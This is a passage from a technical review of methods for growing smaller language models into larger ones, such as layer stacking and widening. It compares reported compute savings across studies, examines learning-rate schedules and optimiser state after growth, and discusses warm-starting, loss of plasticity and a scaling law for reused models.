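$$\Delta\theta = -\lambda(t)\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $m$ and $v$ are the running averages of the weight's gradients and their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

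Suppose a weight's recent gradients are 2, −1, 2 and −1. Using plain averages for simplicity, $m$ is 0.5 and $\sqrt{v}$ is 1.58, so the weight moves by about a third of the learning rate. If the developer then clears the averages and the next gradient is 2, Adam's usual correction for a fresh start makes $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both equal 2, and the weight moves by the full learning rate based on a single batch. When Shen and colleagues cleared the averages, the grown model started at the right loss but then became unstable. Their method keeps the averages for the old layers and sets them to zero only for the new identity blocks.

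The learning rate needs a similar adjustment, because a larger model usually reaches a given loss in fewer steps. In a made-up example, the source took 10,000 steps to reach a loss that the target would have reached from scratch in 7,000, so the grown model should resume at step 7,000 of the target's schedule. Shen and colleagues estimate this ratio on small models and reuse it for large ones. Restarting the schedule made training unstable. A constant learning rate largely removes the problem, and Wang, Ding and colleagues advise growing from a copy of the source saved before its learning rate starts to fall.

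Shen and colleagues grow the smaller model once further compute stops lowering its loss quickly. For a GPT-2 model with 768 million parameters, starting with half the layers saved 37% of total compute compared with training from scratch for 5,000 steps, 11% compared with 10,000 steps, and 6% compared with 14,000 steps. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly optimal, following an older scaling law, but that is only about 7 tokens per parameter. The saving would presumably be smaller still at 20 tokens per parameter, which later became standard.

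They also saved slightly more by adding layers than by widening. For fourfold growth, measured at 10,000 steps, adding layers saved 7.3% and widening saved 5.3%. Wang, Ding and colleagues also got better results from doubling the layers than from doubling the experts, but their deeper model had more active parameters (997 million, compared with 892 million).

Bu found the optimiser's state less important. Keeping it for the old layers only, copying it to the new layers as well, and clearing it entirely all worked in terms of final loss, though copying was less stable. The two results are compatible if the state mainly affects training right after growth, which is when Shen and colleagues saw the trouble. In that case, not having the state would matter less to developers who can download only a model's weights.

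### Why a good start is a poor guide

Identity blocks appeal to researchers because the grown model starts with the same loss as the source model. In *Landscape-Aware Growing*, Karp, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a low loss right after growth leads to a better model later. They trained a 12-layer BERT for 500,000 steps and grew it to 16 layers in 30 ways, varying where the new layers went, whether they alternated with old layers or sat together in blocks, and whether they were copied or randomly initialized. They then trained each version for another 100,000 steps.

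The correlation between the loss just after growth and the final loss was −0.51, so versions that started with a lower loss tended to finish with a higher one. The version with the lowest starting loss ended at 1.7875, four fifths of the way from the best of the 30 versions, at 1.7461, to the worst. But after 5,000 steps of further training, the correlation between current and final loss was 0.98, and the eventual best version already had the lowest loss after about 50 steps.

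Karp and colleagues explain this with two phases of training. In the first, the network adapts to its new layers, and the loss falls quickly while the ranking is still changing. In the second, progress is slower and more predictable. The outcome depends on how good a solution lies near the starting point, and the starting loss gives little information about that.

They turned this into a simple procedure that trains every candidate for 200 steps and keeps the one with the lowest loss. For 30 candidates this takes 6,000 steps, or 6% of the training that followed, and in the BERT test it picked the best one. Some of the 30 candidates started within about 0.002 of the source's loss, but none preserved it exactly, so the result is only indirect evidence about identity blocks.

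### How grown models differ inside

Two models with the same loss can be good at different things, and growing in depth seems to favour reasoning over recall. Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, found this with MIDAS, a method that starts with a few layers and repeatedly duplicates the middle block. A model with blocks A, B and C becomes A B B C. Their 24-layer model grew from 4 layers in six stages, with the length of stage $i$ proportional to $i^2$. Its cost relative to training at full depth throughout follows from the schedule:

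$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{6} i \cdot i^2}{6\sum_{i=1}^{6} i^2} = \frac{441}{546} \approx 0.81.$$

The reported 24% speedup counts every stage. The table gives scores for standard training first and MIDAS second. The models could use a calculator for the mathematics.

| Parameters | Loss | Questions answered from memory | Questions about a supplied text | Mathematical word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
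| 1.5 billion | 1.996 / 2.009 | 13.2 / 11.7 | 33.3 / 36.3 | 23.5 / 29.0 |
| 2 billion | 1.926 / 1.929 | 15.2 / 15.7 | 39.1 / 40.2 | 27.1 / 38.2 |
| 8 billion | 1.841 / 1.844 | 21.1 / 21.8 | 39.6 / 40.0 | 34.9 / 43.1 |

The grown models have a slightly higher loss in every row but do much better on the word problems. Duplication alone doesn't explain this improvement. When Saunshi and colleagues copied the last block instead of the middle one, on the same schedule, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 17.3 on the word problems, well below the score from standard training. They think the last layers have a special role that copying disrupts.

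They also noticed that the duplicated blocks still had similar weights at the end of training. This resembles a looped model, which runs the same layers several times, and they conjectured that repeating a computation is what helps with reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) supports the conjecture by showing a very similar advantage in looped models, but doesn't explain why it occurs. The resemblance is only partial because, as *From Growing to Looping* (2026) points out, a looped model has fewer distinct parameters, whereas a depth-grown model leaves every layer free to change and has the same final structure as an ordinary model.

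Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, repeated the experiment with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and examined their layers. The "curse of depth" is a known weakness of current transformers: their later layers often contribute little. On a task that involves tracking the values of variables, the standard 24-layer model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

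After training, the middle of the grown network also had a repeating structure of four-layer groups, matching the four layers the growth method had added at a time. Swapping two neighbouring groups did fairly little damage to the grown network, although it badly hurt the standard model. Reversing the order of the layers within a group damaged the grown network much more. Within each group, the attention layers contributed least at the start and most at the end, and the third layer used the results of nearly all the earlier ones.

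Kapl and colleagues also tried a variant, LIDAS, which copies the layers around the exact midpoint instead of the nearest whole block. At 1.7 billion parameters, it matched the standard model's loss and scored 18.6 on word problems, against 16.1 for MIDAS and 13.8 for standard training. But further training on mathematical text cut LIDAS's lead over the standard model from 4.8 points to 1.3. A standard model may therefore be able to gain part of the advantage later by training on suitable data.

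It is also unclear whether reasoning improves because the model uses its later layers more. In the same study, LN-Scaling, a method designed to make later layers contribute more, made the model rely on them less. The 1.7-billion-parameter LN-Scaling model still scored 44.4 on simple synthetic reasoning tasks, compared with 40.9 for MIDAS and 34.8 for standard training. It did worse than both on word problems.

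## How much computing does growing save in controlled comparisons?

Most of the savings reported in the last two sections come from researchers testing their own methods, each with a different model, dataset and length of training. A fair ranking requires testing every method with the same data and compute budget. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first systematic comparison of this kind for large language models, and found that stacking saved about a third of total compute. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested stacking on smaller models in *No Train No Gain*, and found that most of its advantage disappeared in longer runs. The two teams handled the learning rate differently, which affects how far the one-third figure can be trusted.

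### Eight ways to grow the same model

Du and colleagues sorted existing methods by how they fill in the new weights. A method can copy trained weights, learn combinations of them as LiGO does, set some of the new weights to zero, or draw the new weights at random and mask them temporarily. Each of these four approaches can add layers or widen existing ones, which makes eight methods.

For every method, they trained a source model with 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, grew it to 1.1 billion parameters and trained the result on another 97.5 billion tokens. They trained the from-scratch model on 100 billion tokens. Excluding the token tables, the grown model had four times as many parameters as the source, so training the source on 10 billion tokens took as much compute as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion. The total compute was therefore the same with growing as with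 training from scratch.

They report a speedup, defined as

$$\frac{C_{\text{scratch}}}{C_{\text{source}} + C_{\text{after}}} - 1.$$

Under this definition, a 50% speedup saves 33% of the compute, because training from scratch takes 1.5 times as much compute as growing. The table converts the reported speedups into the compute each method needed to reach the same loss, relative to training from scratch.

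| New weights | Adding layers | Widening |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of trained weights | 33% less | 1% more |
| Learned combinations | 33% less | 18% more |
| Zeros | 32% less | 22% more |
| Random, behind a mask | 35% more | 16% more |

Stacking, the top left entry, did best by a small margin. Its final loss was 2.151, against 2.204 for the model trained from scratch, and it averaged 52.8% on seven standard tests, against 50.1%. Pythia-1B, a public model of similar size, scored 50.5% after the same number of tokens, so the baseline wasn't unusually weak. Du and colleagues grew the model in one step, and they suspect the masked random layers did badly because that method is meant to use many small steps.

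Widening saved nothing in Du and colleagues' tests, which conflicts with the savings other researchers report for LiGO, HyperCloning and later methods. The results may differ because Du and colleagues used simple rules and did not adjust the learning rate after growth, whereas the widening methods of Ma and Yu depend on such adjustments. Their follow-up test supports this explanation by showing that plain splitting could be improved. Mixing 20% random noise into the widened model's weights raised its average accuracy by 0.41 points after 40 billion tokens.

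### Larger models and longer runs

The largest test used a model with 7 billion parameters. The stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a model trained from scratch reached with 300 billion. That saves 35% of the tokens, which the paper's abstract reports as a 54.6% speedup. The cluster processed about 100 billion tokens a day, so stacking cut the run from three days to just under two.

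The 194 billion includes the source, again at 2.5 billion, or little more than 1% of the total. Those 2.5 billion replaced about 108 billion tokens of full-size training, 43 times as much. The stacked model's lead grew from about 46 billion tokens, when the from-scratch run had reached 160 billion, to 106 billion at the end. A head start alone should have kept the lead constant and would make so high a ratio hard to explain, so the stacked model seems to have learned faster as well as started further along.

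In a separate test, Du and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters on 750 billion tokens, far beyond the compute-optimal amount. The compute saved by stacking fell from 35% at 400 billion tokens to 24% at 700 billion. The researchers fitted a curve to the difference in loss and extended it to 8 trillion tokens, where it still predicted a lower loss for the stacked model. That is more than ten times the length of the actual run, and even if a small difference in loss remained, the percentage of compute saved could be well below a third.

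The stacked model kept its advantage after both models had the same tuning on example instructions. The stacked 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 290 billion tokens before tuning, averaged 57.3% on the seven tests, compared with 55.8% for the from-scratch model, which was trained on 400 billion. Stacking also saved 37% to 38% of the computing on Samba, a design that mixes attention with another type of layer.

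### When to grow, and how far

To find the best time to grow, Du and colleagues stacked sources trained on between zero and 50 billion tokens, then compared the results at equal total compute. Stacking an untrained source was no better than ordinary training, so the benefit comes from what the source has learned rather than from starting with repeated layers. A source trained on just 1 billion tokens helped noticeably. Past a certain point, training the source further was less useful than using that compute to train the larger model.

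They summarised the best amount of source training, $d$ tokens, with a formula in which $N$ is the target's parameter count and $C$ the total compute in FLOP:

$$\log_{10} d = 0.88\log_{10} N + \frac{163.27}{\log_{10} C} - 5.74.$$

For a model like Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, $C$ is about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ and the three terms are 8.66, 7.12 and −5.74. Their sum, about 10.05, is the base-10 logarithm of the number of tokens, so the source would train on about 11 billion tokens. Because the source would be a quarter of the target's size, that is about 6 tokens per source parameter. For Llama 2 70B, the formula gives 42 billion tokens, or about 2.4 per source parameter. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model used in the fit had 3 billion parameters.

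The best growth factor was between 2 and 4, and Du and colleagues recommend 4. Stacking a two-layer source to 32 layers still beat training from scratch, but a one-layer source did worse. Bu later made one-layer sources work with a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Growing in a single step also beat growing gradually. After 100 billion tokens, a model grown directly from 6 layers to 24 scored 2.4 points higher than one grown to 12 layers first. The choice of layers to repeat mattered too, as repeating only the first three of six was worse than not growing at all.

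This advice suits a developer who is about to train a new model and is willing to train a small one first. The main comparisons provide little evidence for a developer who already has a well-trained model, because every source model in them was trained so lightly that including the computing used to train it barely changed the result.

### How an unfinished decay can look like a saving

Kaddour and colleagues argue that many reported speedups appear only because the from-scratch run had not finished its decay.

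Suppose two runs each take 100,000 steps. The first grows by stacking and finishes in 80 hours because its early steps use fewer layers. The second trains at full size throughout and takes 100 hours. The losses below are invented.

| Run | Decay ends after | Loss after 80 hours | Loss after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked | 80 hours | 2.40 | Already finished |
| From scratch, long schedule | 100 hours | 2.48 | 2.40 |
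| From scratch, short schedule | 80 hours | 2.41 | Already finished |

In the first two rows, the stacked run reaches 2.40 in 80 hours and the from-scratch run takes 100, an apparent saving of 20%. Nearly all of that saving comes from comparing a finished run with one whose learning-rate decay was scheduled for later. A developer with only 80 hours would have shortened the schedule, as in the third row, and ended up within 0.01 of the stacked model.

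Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake in several papers, including the 2019 paper by Gong's team. The mistake is easy to make because giving both runs the same number of steps seems fair. Kaddour's team recommends setting the budget in advance, scheduling the learning-rate decay to end when the budget runs out, and comparing only the final models.

### Stacking with the decay finished

They applied this rule to a 120-million-parameter version of BERT and to T5, another Google model, which learns by restoring missing stretches of text. Each run had a budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single GPU. To make timings comparable across machines, they multiplied the number of steps by the time one step takes on a reference machine. Unlike a FLOP count, this measure includes delays from moving data.

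The stacked models began with a quarter of their final layers and doubled in depth twice. In a 24-hour run, the doublings came after 3 and 7.2 hours, the same fractions of the run that Gong's team used. The budget included the time spent training the smaller models.

Kaddour and colleagues tested six training methods, and only stacking consistently gave a lower training loss than ordinary training. That gap almost disappeared as the training budget rose to 24 hours. Scores were less consistent on the later tasks, which included GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and SNI, which tests whether a model follows written instructions.

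| Test | Training | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (BERT) | From scratch | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| GLUE (BERT) | Stacked | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| SuperGLUE (BERT) | From scratch | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| SuperGLUE (BERT) | Stacked | 58.6 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| SNI (T5) | From scratch | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| SNI (T5) | Stacked | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |

On SNI, the stacked model scored higher after 6 hours than the from-scratch model did after 12, a saving of at least half the training time. With 24 hours, the from-scratch model finished slightly ahead. On GLUE, the trend was the opposite, with the stacked model 1.1 points ahead at 24 hours, but the from-scratch scores varied by about that much between repeats.

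Kaddour and colleagues conclude that no method they tested improved performance on later tasks at the 24-hour budget, though the evidence for stacking is more mixed than this suggests. The experiment does show that a large early lead can vanish by the end of a properly scheduled run. It can't show what would happen in a model fifty times larger that trains for weeks, and they acknowledge that their results may not carry over to much longer training.

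### Do later studies answer the objection?

Du and colleagues cite this criticism as a reason for their long runs, but they stopped those runs before the learning rate had finished decaying. They set a cosine schedule for a large number of tokens and trained until other jobs needed the cluster.

The stacked run was also unfinished, so this isn't quite the mistake in the example. If both runs followed the same schedule, as the listed settings suggest, the from-scratch model at 300 billion tokens had a lower learning rate than the stacked model at 194 billion, which would have favoured the from-scratch model. Still, the 35% comes from comparing two models partway through training. Learning-rate decay could narrow the gap between them or leave it unchanged, and only a comparison of two finished runs would show which.

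In 2026, Mallik and colleagues did finish the learning-rate decay, scaling it to each run's budget so that runs of 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter all ended at a low learning rate. Growth still had an advantage. A growth factor of 2 gave the most reliable gains, which were largest below 20 tokens per parameter and shrank as training went on. The researchers widened models instead of adding layers, went no higher than 1.2 billion parameters and did not count the computing used to train the source model, so their experiment was not a repeat of the 7-billion-parameter test.

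They also checked whether growth looked better only because the baselines were badly tuned. They tuned each method separately on small networks fitting an artificial function. The gap between the best results from growth and from training from scratch narrowed as the growth factor rose.

The gains therefore faded in several studies. Kaddour and colleagues saw this in BERT and T5, Mallik and colleagues in widened GPT-2-style models, and Shen and colleagues in a deepened GPT-2. The saving also faded in Du's 410-million-parameter model, but much more slowly, and it was still 24% at about 1,700 tokens per parameter. Adding layers may give a longer-lasting benefit than widening, or the saving might have shrunk further if the learning-rate decay had finished. The best counterexample is Bu's 78% saving, where both models finished their decay, but that comparison has the limits described earlier.

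### Equal additional compute against equal total compute

Du and colleagues grew models that had barely begun training, whereas Wang, Ding and colleagues started from well-trained ones, which is closer to the situation of a company with an existing model. They took saved copies of their 3-billion-parameter mixture of experts from 12 points in its training and doubled the layers of each by interposition. They then trained each resulting 6-billion-parameter model with the same additional $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

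In a second test they held total compute roughly equal, so a target grown from a later copy got less training after growth. Each accuracy below is the average of two scores, one on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and one on a group of six simpler question-answering tests. The last column averages the final readings, usually six, because single readings are noisy.

| Source's training steps | Final accuracy, equal additional compute | Late accuracy, equal total compute |
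|---|---|---|
| 0 (from scratch) | 38.79 | 45.8 |
| 8,000 | 42.07 | 47.0 |
| 24,000 | 46.00 | 47.3 |
| 40,000 | 47.00 | 47.0 |
| 56,000 | 47.37 | 45.7 |
| 64,000 | 47.81 | 45.4 |
| 88,000 | 48.99 | Not tested |

With equal additional compute, a better-trained source model almost always gives a better target model. The gain from 38.79 (trained from scratch) to 48.99 is 10.2 points, but the first 24,000 steps of source training account for 7.2 of them. The from-scratch score is also a low one, since the same model scored 39.15 shortly before and 41.56 shortly after.

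The size of the gain mostly reflects what the source model could already do. Just before growth, the 88,000-step source scored 47.91. Doubling its layers and training the larger model for another $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP added only about 1.1 points. The from-scratch model started without the source's earlier training, which had used about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP by the usual estimate (counting only active parameters), about five times as much as the training after growth.

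In the test at equal total compute, this advantage disappears and the two approaches perform about equally. Models grown early or in the middle of the source's training were 1 to 1.5 points ahead, while those grown latest were slightly behind. When training the source has used most of the compute, too little remains for the larger model to benefit from its added layers. Wang, Ding and colleagues suggest using at least the same order of magnitude of compute after growth as before it.

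A lead of 1 to 1.5 points is hard to judge when the overall average can move by 2 points from one reading to the next. Much of that movement comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the from-scratch model's score dropped from 62 to 47 over the last 4,000 steps. MMLU scores were steadier, and the grown models had a clearer lead there at the end of training. The from-scratch model scored 44.5, and the models grown after 8,000 to 40,000 steps scored 46.1 to 47.0. This suggests that growth has a small real advantage at equal total compute.

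All the grown models trained at a constant learning rate, so it is unclear whether that advantage would remain after a full learning-rate decay. The constant rate also put the latest sources at a disadvantage, because their learning rate had already begun to fall and then jumped back up after growth. That may be why the source with 96,000 steps led to a slightly worse target (48.52) than the one with 88,000.

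The two teams' recommendations differ because they count computing differently. Du and colleagues include the computing used to train the source, so they advise training it very briefly. Wang, Ding and colleagues find that copies taken later in the source's training work better if that training has already been done, but their total-compute results also favour growing well before the source has used most of the budget.

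### From 17 billion to 70 billion parameters

The same team then grew a larger mixture of experts twice.

| Stage | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 17 billion | 2.1 billion | About 600 billion |
| After doubling the layers | 35 billion | 3.5 billion | 300 billion |
| After doubling the experts | 70 billion | 5.6 billion | 100 billion |

The final model averaged 64.17, which is 2.21 points above the 35-billion-parameter model it grew from and 5.62 above the original source. It also scored 6.18 points more than a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. The paper's headline improvement of 10.6% is this 6.18-point gap divided by the from-scratch model's score.

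As in the smaller test, the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the source model, which Wang, Ding and colleagues put at $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The usual estimate for the two later stages together is about $9.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. If the from-scratch model received only as much compute as those two stages, it had a little under 60% of the grown model's total.

One comparison did use equal total compute, but it was between the grown 70-billion-parameter model and the 17-billion-parameter model with extra training. The 70-billion-parameter model won by 2.96 points. This result can help a company that already has a small model decide whether to grow it or keep training it. A company starting from nothing can't use it to decide whether to train a small model first, because that would require a comparison with a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with the full budget.

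None of the models in the growth sequence had its learning rate lowered at the end of training, so the scores come from unfinished models. The objection of Kaddour and colleagues therefore also applies at the largest scale tested here.

### The results side by side

The table lists these experiments alongside the main results from earlier sections. The highest percentage savings mostly come from leaving out the computing used to train the smaller model or from keeping the learning rate constant, but Bu's result is an exception.

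| Study | Target | Growth factor | From-scratch baseline | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Panda and colleagues (LiGO) | GPT-2, 345 million | 2.9 | Same loss | Additional | 22.5% saved |
| Samragh and colleagues | 1.3 to 2.9 billion | 2.9 to 3.7 | Same average accuracy | Additional | 55% to 75% saved |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-2, 768 million | Layers doubled | 10,000 steps | Total | 11% saved |
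| Ma and colleagues | GPT-2 design | Width doubled | Constant learning rate | Both | 83% saved (additional), 55% (total) |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.5 billion active | 3.3 (active) | Same 200 billion tokens | Total | 35% less compute, loss 0.9% higher |
| Bu | 7 billion | 47 | Finished decay | Total | 78% saved, loss within 0.2% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | BERT, 120 million; T5-Base | Layers quadrupled | Finished decay | Total, in hours | Lower training loss, nearly level at 24 hours |
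| Du and colleagues | 7 billion, 300 billion tokens | 4 | Unfinished decay | Total | 35% saved |
| Du and colleagues | 410 million, 700 billion tokens | 4 | Unfinished decay | Total | 24% saved |
| Mallik and colleagues | Up to 1.2 billion | 2 most reliable | Finished decay | Additional | Gains largest below 20 tokens per parameter |
| Wang, Ding and colleagues | 6 billion | 1.9 | Grown models had no decay | Additional | Up to 10.2 points higher |
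| Wang, Ding and colleagues | 6 billion | 1.9 | Grown models had no decay | Total | About level; very late growth slightly worse |
| Wang, Ding and colleagues | 70 billion | 3.9, in two steps | Grown models had no decay | Additional | 6.18 points higher |

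## When is it better to start from scratch?

Several of the savings in the last section shrank as training went on. If the grown model's lead keeps shrinking, a model trained from scratch eventually catches up, and in some experiments it moves ahead even when the compute used to train the source model isn't counted. Which model ends up better depends on how long the source model was trained, how much larger the target model is, and how long the developer plans to train the target.

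### When trained weights are a bad start

The problem also appears when the model stays the same size. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until it stopped improving. They then continued training it on the whole collection. They also trained a second network from random weights on the whole collection. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network classified 74.4% of new images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. On an easier collection of house numbers, the scores were almost equal.

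Both halves of the data came from the same collection, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap. A few passes through the first half were enough to hurt performance. When the images arrived 1,000 at a time and the network trained to completion after each addition, the gap widened as more data came in.

Ash and Adams tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate. Some warm-started networks matched the ones trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little in common with their starting weights, so the later training had in effect erased the first half.

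The likely cause is an imbalance in the gradients. A network that already fits the old images gets small gradients from them and much larger ones from the new images, so it doesn't learn from the two sets as a fresh network would. The remedy is to shrink every weight and add a little noise before training resumes. Shrink-zero-perturb later extended this idea to widening a network.

In a network with three layers, ReLU activations and no biases, halving all the weights divides the scores that go into the final softmax by eight. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's predictions don't change, but its confidence in them is much lower. This raises its loss on the old images, and their gradients grow back towards the size of those from the new images. With its weights shrunk to 60% of their size, the network matched the accuracy of training from scratch and trained much faster.

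These classifiers saw the same images hundreds of times, whereas a language model usually reads most of its text only once or a few times, so a gap between training and test accuracy is less of a concern. In an experiment closer to a language model's situation, Ash and Adams trained a network on one image collection and then on part of another. The warm start often helped when the second dataset was small, but with enough data a network trained from scratch frequently did better, and they could not easily predict how much data that would take. Shrinking and perturbing the weights did at least as well as the better of warm starting and training from scratch.

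Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn "loss of plasticity". *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found severe losses in networks that learned thousands of image tasks in a row. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that two standard methods for learning from rewards could lose the ability to update a network's weights. According to Mallik and colleagues, the usual signs include neurons that never activate and weights that keep getting larger. A language model that grows once goes through one change instead of thousands, so these results show that the problem exists, but not how large it is when a model is grown.

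### A scaling law for reused models

Liew and Kato measured this for language models in more than 450 training runs. They trained source models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and saved copies during training. In some runs, they kept the model the same size and continued training on code or mathematics. In others, they enlarged the model, usually to twice its size, by stacking or function-preserving widening, and continued training on web text. Each run ended with its own learning-rate decay.

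Let $D_1$ be the number of tokens the source trained on and $D_2$ the number used after growth. For a given source size, the final loss follows

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \ln D_1} + E.$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that more training text can't remove. The factor $D_1^{-\alpha_1}$ is the head start, since more source training makes the rest of the loss smaller. The exponent on $D_2$ sets how quickly further training lowers that part. The $\alpha_3$ term makes this rate, $\alpha_2 - \alpha_3 \ln D_1$, smaller the longer the source has trained.

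For stacking, adding the extra term reduced the law's typical prediction error from 0.0078 to 0.0028. Liew and Kato also needed the term when they grew copies of the source model saved before its learning rate had fallen, so raising the rate again after a decay can't be the whole cause of the effect it captures.

A second fit covers all the source sizes by adding a term for the parameter count. For stacking, its coefficients are $\alpha_1 = 0.087$, $\alpha_2 = 0.119$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.003$. For a source trained on 10 billion tokens, $\ln D_1$ is about 23, so the rate is $0.119 - 0.003 \times 23 = 0.050$. The table gives the share of the token-dependent loss that a model removes by training on ten times as much text.

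| Starting point | Rate | Removed by ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.092 | 19% |
| Source trained on 10 billion tokens | 0.050 | 11% |
| Source trained on 100 billion tokens | 0.043 | 9% |
| Source trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 8B | 0.028 | 6% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the longest-trained source models in the fit were trained on about 74 billion tokens. The law also can't hold indefinitely, because the rate would reach zero at around $10^{17}$ tokens. Liew and Kato expect the law to break down well before that.

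The slowdown is surprisingly specific to growth. For models that kept their size and continued training on code, $\alpha_3$ was only 0.001. At that value, a source model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text has a rate of about 0.103, close to the 0.113 of a model trained on code from scratch.

### A head start and a slower pace

A well-trained source can give the grown model a lower loss but a slower rate of improvement, so Liew and Kato's result is compatible with that of Wang, Ding and colleagues, who found that better-trained sources almost always gave better grown models when the additional compute was equal. Wang, Ding and colleagues measured how good the grown model was at a fixed point, whereas Liew and Kato's exponent measures how fast it was still improving.

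The law shows how the two effects trade off. Compare two sources of the same size, one trained on $a$ tokens and the other on a larger number $b$. The ratio of their token-dependent losses after growth is

$$\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{-\alpha_1 + \alpha_3 \ln D_2}.$$

Suppose $a$ is 10 billion and $b$ is 100 billion. After 10 billion further tokens, the better-trained source has a token-dependent loss about 4% lower. After a trillion, the difference is 1%. The two losses are equal when $\ln D_2 = \alpha_1/\alpha_3$, and beyond that point the less-trained source has the lower loss. This point doesn't depend on $a$ or $b$, so the law predicts that the loss curves for all sources of a given size meet at the same number of further tokens.

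In the tests by Wang, Ding and colleagues, the additional compute was enough to train on roughly 50 billion tokens after growth, while the source models had already trained on up to about 380 billion. With so little training afterward, the head start from the source models would likely determine the result.

Liew and Kato ran two long experiments to look for the point where training from scratch overtakes growing a smaller model. In the larger experiment, they stacked a trained 0.5-billion-parameter model into a 1-billion-parameter one and trained it on up to 258 billion tokens.

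| Tokens after growth | Loss, source trained on 9.2 billion tokens | Loss, source trained on 73.8 billion tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 billion | 2.1997 | 2.1913 | 0.0083 |
| 185 billion | 2.1823 | 2.1764 | 0.0060 |
| 221 billion | 2.1780 | 2.1728 | 0.0052 |
| 258 billion | 2.1659 | 2.1616 | 0.0043 |

The better-trained source stayed ahead, but its lead halved. Each loss has an estimated error of 0.0012 to 0.0016, so the narrowing is fairly clear, but it is little evidence of when, or whether, the lines would cross.

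The other experiment grew a model from 15 million to 30 million parameters and trained it on up to 28 billion tokens, more than 900 per parameter. The model grown from the least-trained source was slightly ahead after 9 and 18 billion tokens and slightly behind after 28 billion, but by then the difference was smaller than the random variation between runs. Liew and Kato conclude they have no clear evidence of a crossing.

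The published coefficients are too imprecise to show where the curves should cross. With $\alpha_3 = 0.003$, the curves cross at about 4 trillion tokens, but this coefficient is given to only one significant digit. Any value from 0.0025 to 0.0035 rounds to 0.003, and across that range the crossing falls anywhere between 62 billion and more than a thousand trillion tokens. A value of about 0.0033 best matches the losses in the table and would put the crossing at a few hundred billion tokens, not far beyond the end of the longest run.

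When a developer can choose among free copies of one source, the longest-trained copy is usually best, unless the target will train for an extremely long time.

### When the from-scratch model overtakes

In Liew and Kato's step from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters, every grown model was ahead at small token budgets, but the from-scratch model eventually passed them. By their fit, a from-scratch model of this size reaches a loss of about 2.15 after 148 billion tokens, while the grown models in the table were at 2.19 to 2.20. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the source model, so growth would have compared even less well for a developer who trained the source model just to grow it.

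This is hard to reconcile with the stacking results of Du and colleagues, who still saw a 24% saving at about 1,700 tokens per parameter. Their source models had barely begun training, which should make the grown model learn faster under Liew and Kato's law, and they stopped both runs before the learning rate had finished decaying. Network shape may also matter. Stacking turned Liew and Kato's 26-layer source into a model with 52 fairly narrow layers, whereas their standard 1-billion-parameter design has 30 wider ones. If they used that design for the from-scratch model, its better shape could explain part of its lead.

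Liew and Kato also estimate a break-even point for larger models. They compare a model trained from scratch on $D$ tokens with one trained on $D$ tokens before growth and another $D$ after it. The grown model has the lower loss until $D$ reaches the break-even point $D^*$, beyond which training from scratch does better. They estimate that $D^*$ is 13 trillion tokens for a source with 100 billion parameters, and find that it falls as models get larger.

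The 13 trillion estimate is too unreliable to plan around. The rounded coefficients reproduce it, but they also predict a loss of 1.99 for the first run in the table, where the measured loss was 2.20. Raising $\alpha_3$ to 0.0033 roughly corrects that prediction and lowers the break-even point for the 100-billion-parameter source by a factor of thousands. Because the estimate is so sensitive to a digit the paper doesn't print, it can't show whether growth would beat training from scratch at that size. The observation that training from scratch overtakes growth at 1 billion parameters doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

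### Why would a well-trained source learn more slowly?

One clue is that models grown from longer-trained sources had larger gradients. Liew and Kato interpret this as a sign that heavy training leaves the weights in a steep part of the loss landscape, where a small step changes the loss a lot and useful progress is harder. They also checked other suspected signs of lost plasticity, but the size of the weights rose and then fell during source training, which didn't match the slowdown, and the jumpiness of the loss curve showed no clear trend.

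They also give a simplified model that produces the same mathematical form. Suppose the things a network can learn are arranged in a tree in which each branch splits into $k$ smaller ones, and things deeper in the tree are rarer. With a constant $\lambda$ for how fast they become rarer, the loss falls with the exponent $\lambda/\ln k$. If source training opens up more branches, multiplying $k$ by $D_1^{\delta}$, the exponent becomes

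$$\frac{\lambda}{\ln k + \delta \ln D_1} \approx \alpha - \theta \ln D_1,$$

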